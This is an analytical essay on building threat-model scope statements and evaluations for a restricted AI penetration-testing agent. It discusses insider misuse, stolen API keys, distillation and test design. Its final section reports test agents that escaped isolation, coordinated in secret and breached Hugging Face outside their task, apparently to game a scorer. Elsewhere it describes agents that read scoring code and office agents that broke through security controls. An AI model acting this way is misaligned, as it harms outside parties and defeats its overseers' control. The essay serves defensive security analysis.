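Restricted release lets a developer help defenders before a wider release gives attackers the same capability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives invited organisations access to the company's Mythos models to find and repair flaws in important software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work. Refusing all access would therefore deprive defenders of this help.

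Before Glasswing, Anthropic had a vetting system for exempting some customers from its biological classifiers. Under the 2025 rules, it checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. It exempted only organisations it already had a relationship with, monitored how they used the exemption, and could switch the classifiers back on. Its 2024 plans also mentioned judging whether the intended use was beneficial. These are examples of what a developer can look for, though the checks for an intrusion tool may be stricter.

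All of these checks concern the organisation. A security firm with 500 employees could pass them all and still employ someone who wants to rob a hospital. The firm's good record is little evidence about a tester who joined last month. The developer could ask for a list of named users, but it would still rely on the firm to know its staff.

That tester would also be hard to spot, because an authorized break-in looks much like an unauthorized one. To tell them apart, the developer would need a list of the systems the firm may test and would have to compare it with the systems the agent attacks. A classifier that only detects hacking would flag the whole firm, which is why approved users get exemptions.

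Attackers can also steal an approved user's access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used stolen customer accounts or API keys to attack the customers themselves. It caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, so it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had previously asked it to keep nothing. Data kept from a security firm could include details of flaws that its clients haven't fixed yet, which would make Anthropic a more attractive target.

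Someone with approved access might copy part of the model's ability without stealing the weights, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Anthropic counts it as a successful attack if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the other model at dangerous tasks, including cyberattacks. A busy security firm might produce that many transcripts in ordinary work, so volume alone wouldn't reveal the theft.

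Public evidence of such misuse is thin. Most of the cases in the September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the newer Fable or Mythos models, which Anthropic restricts or guards more heavily, was one of illicit distillation. This is a mildly encouraging sign for restricted release, but the report is a selection of notable cases, and a careful insider at an approved firm is the kind of user investigators might miss.

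### Contractors, and a manager who sold exploits

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had got hold of an API key. They worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. The Next Web reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

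These contractors don't fit neatly into any category in Anthropic's security standard. They had permission to use one platform and went beyond it, like the hospital clerk who gets from the billing records into the rest of the network. They couldn't reach the weights, so they weren't sophisticated insiders. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent the theft of weights, not the use of a stolen key. Yet for two weeks, people whom Anthropic hadn't approved could use one of its most capable models for intrusion. There is no public evidence that they attacked anyone with it.

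The quick response is a good argument for keeping restricted models on the developer's own servers, since no one can cut off access to stolen weights in 90 minutes. But Anthropic needed a tip to discover the leak. The time it takes to discover a leak matters more than the time it takes to cut off access, especially if an agent can produce something useful overnight.

The same August report disclosed a larger failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons. Anthropic believes someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

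Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, but that would be less reassuring for an intrusion agent.

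The failure is also good evidence of what happens when a threat model leaves people out. February's risk report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The 50,000 contractors had been left out of the analysis, so nobody had checked whether they were harmless. The report rated the danger from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in that period to "low".

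The closest confirmed case of a trusted person selling intrusion tools doesn't involve AI. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker for promised cryptocurrency payments.

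Williams was a senior manager at a company that knew how valuable its products were, yet he took them for years. His case is a counterexample to the assumption that vetting and seniority rule someone out as an attacker. One case can't establish how often this happens, and AI developers may have better or worse controls. Exploits are also easier to copy unnoticed than model weights because they are much smaller.

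### Whether to include these insiders

Developers have fair reasons to exclude insiders who can reach the weights from the attackers they promise to stop. People have to work with the weights to build and run models, and each extra approval slows them down. Security also takes staff. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees and had 5.2% in security roles when it activated the standard. Stopping a determined engineer who knows how the controls work could take far more resources, and a developer that promised to do so might not be able to keep the promise.

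Disclosing a gap in protection is also useful, because customers and regulators can then plan for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* credits Anthropic for stating openly that state theft is out of scope, and the company deserves the same credit for stating that sophisticated insiders are. If developers faced legal penalties or bad press for stating exclusions but not for making vague promises, they would learn to make vague promises.

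These are good reasons not to claim to stop such insiders, but much weaker reasons to leave them out of the analysis. A developer can estimate what would happen if an engineer published the weights, even if it can't prevent this. The estimate would help the developer judge how quickly software makers need to fix flaws before there is a powerful model to steal, and decide whether to build the most dangerous version at all. It would also show how much the assessments of outsiders depend on safeguards that a single person could remove.

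The case for including developer insiders is stronger for an intrusion tool than for the biological risks Anthropic considered in 2025. Brief access can be enough to do harm, one leak can help attackers at every skill level, and a low-access employee can use the tool to gain high-level access. I expect these reasons to matter less when free models are nearly as good, because a leak would then give attackers little they don't already have.

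Employees of approved users are a simpler case because a developer chooses whom to approve, can watch how they use the model and can cancel their access. The arguments about cost and feasibility don't justify leaving these employees out. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview show that people whom a developer only partly controls can get more access than it intended.

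## Writing the scope statement and testing it

A scope statement lists the attackers a threat model includes, those it excludes, and the reason for each decision. Suppose a developer plans to sell an AI agent for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The developer will sell the agent only to security firms it has vetted.

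The list of attackers depends on how the developer releases the agent, so it writes down its assumptions first:

- The agent runs on the developer's own servers, and the weights stay there.
- Forty firms use it through named accounts, each with a computing limit of $5,000 a month.
- Each firm submits a list of the client systems it may attack.
- The version for the public refuses to attack real systems.
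- The baseline for uplift is the best AI tools that anyone could download on 1 October 2026.
- The outsiders in scope are those whose operations would reach at most OC3 without the agent.

If the developer later published the weights, the account limits and client lists would no longer protect anyone, and the developer would have to write a new scope statement.

### The attackers and the decisions

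A hospital stands for the organisations that someone might attack with the agent. The first table describes each attacker, and the second records what the developer decides.

| Attacker | Attributes without the agent | Relation to each organisation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | One person who uses chatbots and can't hack; under $1,000; a month | Outsider to the developer, the firm and the hospital | Large, with someone else's login |
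| Criminal group | Ten experienced hackers who build AI tools; up to $1 million; three months | Outsiders to all three | More victims, perhaps better-defended ones |
| State team | 100 specialists; up to $10 million; a year | Outsiders to all three | Saved labour; amount unknown |
| Billing clerk | One person who uses chatbots and can't hack; a few hundred dollars; free weekends | Employee of the hospital; outsider to the other two | Large, with someone else's login |
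| Rogue tester | One professional hacker; $10,000; several months | Employee of the firm and approved user; outsider to the hospital | More attacks than one person could run |
| Clerk and tester together | As above | One insider at the hospital, one at the firm | Large; the agent starts inside the hospital's network |
| Developer's engineer | One AI expert who can reach the weights | Employee of the developer; outsider to the other two | Use without monitoring |

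| Attacker | Decision | Reason | Remaining risk | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Included | Using a stolen login takes little skill | Attacks before the developer notices | A free model matches the agent |
| Criminal group | Included | Can buy a login or set up a fake security firm | A fake firm passes vetting | Logins appear for sale |
| State team | Excluded for operations above OC3 | The developer can't reliably stop them | More state attacks; stolen weights reach others | A theft, or much better security |
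| Billing clerk | Included for going beyond own permissions | Already past the outer defences | Copying records the clerk may open | A trial finds no gain |
| Rogue tester | Included | The developer can watch and cancel the account | Attacks that look like paid work | Firms stop submitting client lists |
| Clerk and tester together | Included | Each supplies what the other lacks | Advice given in conversation | Criminals start recruiting testers |
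| Developer's engineer | Excluded here | A separate analysis covers theft of the weights | Misuse of an internal version | The other analysis drops the engineer |

The scope statement should say that it excludes the state team because the developer can't stop such a team. It shouldn't claim that the team gains little because its members are already experts. Nobody has tested that claim, and the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 left most of the tactical work to AI. The developer should also decide how it would warn likely victims if the team succeeds.

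If the same intelligence service assigns only ten people to the hospital for three months, the test for the criminal group covers the operation.

The engineer's row relies on a separate analysis of theft, which probably won't cover someone who misuses an internal version without copying anything. The developer has to extend that analysis or move the engineer back into this one.

The expected gains for the novice and the clerk assume that they have obtained a login. A trial can measure those gains, but the developer has to estimate separately how likely they are to obtain the login. If the developer combined the gain and the likelihood into one number, a small result could mean either that the agent gives them little help or that its logins are well protected, and a leak would remove that protection.

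### Turning the rows into tests

Each included row needs a test whose participants, money, time and starting access match the attacker.

| Attacker | Who takes part | Money and time | Effort to draw out the agent's abilities | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 100 people without security training; half get the agent, half the best free tools | The account's limit; a month of evenings | Their own prompts, no coaching | A login to the agent |
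| Criminal group | The agent, run by a few experts who play the gang | Up to $1 million; several sessions over three months | Custom tools, automated workflows and expert hints | A login to the agent |
| Billing clerk | 100 office workers, divided as for the novice | The account's limit; eight weekends | Their own prompts, no coaching | A login to the agent and an ordinary hospital login |
| Rogue tester | Ten penetration testers, with and without the agent | The account's limit; a month | Everything an approved user can do | An approved account |
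| Clerk and tester together | Pairs of one office worker and one tester | The account's limit; a month | As for the rogue tester | An approved account and an ordinary hospital login |

Every test targets a copy of a hospital network, sealed off from the internet. For the tester and the pair, the tests should also record whether the developer's monitoring detects the attack, because the case for including them depends partly on that monitoring.

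The fourth column matches the effort to the attacker's skill with AI, as Zhang recommends. Zhang also suggests representing what an attacker already knows by breaking the attack into subtasks and giving the agent hints for the steps that this attacker could do unaided. Without hints, the agent might fail at a step that any professional would have done by hand, and the test would understate the danger. Using hints also makes the criminal group much cheaper to test, because the developer doesn't have to hire ten hackers for three months. But an evaluator could also give hints for steps the attacker couldn't do alone, so the results should include every hint.

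Zhang points out that participants spend the first part of a test finding their way around. A real clerk has used the hospital's software for years, so the office workers need a few days of practice before the timed test begins. Zhang also recommends dividing the work among the participants when the attacker is an organised group, since a test with one person would not show what a gang can do.

Zhang asks evaluators to justify how the test environment matches the attacker's infrastructure, and they should do the same for the victim's defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on practice networks, where they succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time when nobody was defending. In one scenario, an AI defender kept them off every machine. In another, it tripled the time they needed and cut the number of machines they took over by 45%. Some hospitals have a security team that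 watches the network at night and others don't, so the developer should run each test with and without a defender.

The number of participants limits what a trial can show. Suppose 5% of the people without the agent reach the patient database. With 50 people in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10%, it would need more than 400 in each group. A trial of 100 people that finds no significant difference therefore hasn't ruled out a doubling. Recording how far each person got, instead of only who finished, would provide more information from the same number of volunteers.

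The developer should also decide beforehand what it will do with each possible result, because it is much easier to find reasons to accept a bad result after seeing it. For example, it might commit to requiring a physical security key for every session if clerks with the agent succeed at least 20 percentage points more often.

### How much computing to allow

An AI agent's success depends heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

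The token limit also affects UK AISI's estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could conclude that the agent saves an expert about two hours, when it can save more than a working day.

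Budgets this large are inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average price, even the novice's $1,000 would buy about a hundred attempts. A thief with a security firm's login wouldn't have to pay, so the table lists the account's limit for the novice and the clerk instead of their own savings. Newer models may cost more per token, so the developer should use its own prices.

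UK AISI recommends testing at several token budgets and plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound. The institute warns that its samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Irregular, which ran similar tests, proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If 100 attempts at $10 each produce four successes, each success costs $250. The developer can compare this figure with each attacker's budget. As the token budget per attempt grows, cost per success usually falls at first, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

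The number of attempts matters as much as the budget. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers' results varied greatly between runs. Suppose an agent breaks into a network in 3% of attempts. Ten test runs have a 74% chance of all failing, and the developer may then report that the agent can't break in. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

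A test can also overstate what an agent can do. UK AISI describes models that searched for the code that scores them or looked up existing solutions online. An agent that passes by reading the answer hasn't shown that it can break into a hospital, so someone has to read the records of successful runs. If an agent left its assigned task to find the answer, that is a separate finding worth recording.

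### Common faults and how to spot them

The easiest fault to find is a label without a threshold, such as "moderately skilled actor". A reviewer can give the label to two evaluators and ask each to write down whom they would recruit, for how long and with how much money. If the answers differ widely, the label needs numbers. Zhang notes that several developers promise realistic tests in the same policies that describe the attacker only vaguely. Microsoft's policy, for example, says that the resources used to draw out a model's abilities should reflect those available to attackers, but a reader can't check this without knowing what resources the attackers have.

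Some evaluations test novices and draw conclusions about experts. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the description of the participants with the conclusion. If the developer ran only the trial with 100 untrained volunteers and then wrote that "criminals gain little from the agent", it would have no evidence for the row on the criminal group. The reverse also happens. Experts build elaborate tools around a model, and someone then cites its score as proof of what a teenager could do. Zhang proposes that the document published with each model explain how every test handled each of the six attributes, which would make both mismatches easier to see.

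When a threat model excludes an attacker without giving a reason, later readers can't tell whether the original reason still applies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) excludes four subjects and gives a reason for only one, the misuse of AI by people, which it leaves to a separate literature. That is fine in a survey, which only has to choose its topic. The quickest way to check an exclusion in a threat model is to ask what event would reopen the decision. If nobody can name one, there was probably no clear reason for the exclusion.

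When an author confuses one organisation's insiders with another's, the mistake often shows in the controls cited, such as background checks that only the developer's staff went through. The reviewer can check for this by replacing each "insider" with "employee of" and a named organisation, then seeing whether the sentence is still true.

The last fault, leaving the classes unchanged after a stronger model appears, can be found by comparing dates. A scope statement that predates the current model is suspect even if its tests were good. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks takes an expert 12 hours. Scores near 100% can't show how much more an agent can do, so the developer may need harder tests as well as new results.

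Zhang would have outside auditors check the attacker profiles whenever a developer changes its policy, and check the tests whenever it releases a model. This schedule misses changes outside the developer. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable agent, the danger to the hospital rises even though the developer has released nothing. The reopening events in the table should therefore include other companies' releases.

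### AI agents that attack without being told to

Every row so far describes a person or a group, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

OpenAI had told the agents to attack certain test software as part of a hacking benchmark, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

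METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were looking for a way to get credit for them. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted the benchmark's answers. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long records. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

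These agents fit none of the rows, because OpenAI's staff didn't order the attack and nobody had hijacked the agents.

**A new class of actor.** Despite its title, *The First AI Insider* (2026), from the security vendor AttackIQ, describes the autonomous agent as a third category beside external attackers and insiders. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* more usefully distinguishes an agent that an attacker has hijacked, which it calls an "agentic attack vector", from one that decides by itself to attack, an "agentic threat actor". A hijacked agent needs no new class, because there is still a person behind it. If a criminal plants text on the hospital's network that takes control of the penetration-testing agent, the criminal is the attacker.

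Irregular demonstrated the second kind in a simulated company, where agents with routine office jobs sometimes broke through security controls that blocked their work. Nobody had told them to attack anything, but their instructions stressed that the task was urgent or told them to work around obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that such attacks can happen under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

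A separate class ensures that somebody considers these attacks, but the usual attributes describe an agent poorly. The operator sets the agent's budget and time, and the threat of prison won't deter it. Calling the agent the attacker may also distract from the company that set it up.

DTEX (2026), another security vendor, argues that companies must treat agents as "privileged insiders". SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* recommends limited access, monitoring and human oversight. Treating agents as insiders works well within the organisation that runs them. OpenAI's agents, for example, misused their legitimate access to some of its systems. But they were outsiders to Hugging Face, so the scope statement has to name the organisation here too.

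The comparison with employees also fails when there are many agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale. Security staff who could interview one suspicious employee can't interview 700 agents. Unlike employees, though, agents can't walk through a door or plug in a device without human help.

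**A fault of the system.** Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure what its models could do, but argues that the company should then have relied more on other controls. Chu's survey gives a more general reason to look at the whole system. Individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm, so there may be no single act that anyone would recognise as an attack.

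This view identifies who can fix the problem, since the developer chooses the training, the instructions and the barriers around the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a compatible position: METR wants investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. But these agents looked for another route when the first was blocked, which an ordinary fault doesn't do. Engineers who planned for them as ordinary faults would underestimate them.

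The three proposals suit different needs. Hugging Face had to defend itself against a capable intruder, whatever its nature, so for its purposes the agents were external attackers. OpenAI needed insider controls for its own systems and had to find the cause. A scope statement can meet all these needs by keeping people and organisations in the list of threat actors and adding a separate entry for agents that attack without instruction. The entry should state which organisation runs the agent, what access the agent has at each organisation, and who can shut it down.

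For the penetration-testing agent, the entry would cover attacks that no user requested on systems outside the client's list. If a tester did request the attack, it belongs in the row on the rogue tester. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to keep records of the instructions as well as the agent's actions.

To test the entry, the evaluator gives the agent a job it can't finish using only the systems on the client's list, places forbidden systems within reach on the same sealed network, and counts how often the agent attacks them. Some runs should include instructions to finish at all costs, because Irregular's results suggest that such pressure matters. Others should let several agents work together, because OpenAI's agents achieved things as a group that METR thinks they probably couldn't have done alone.
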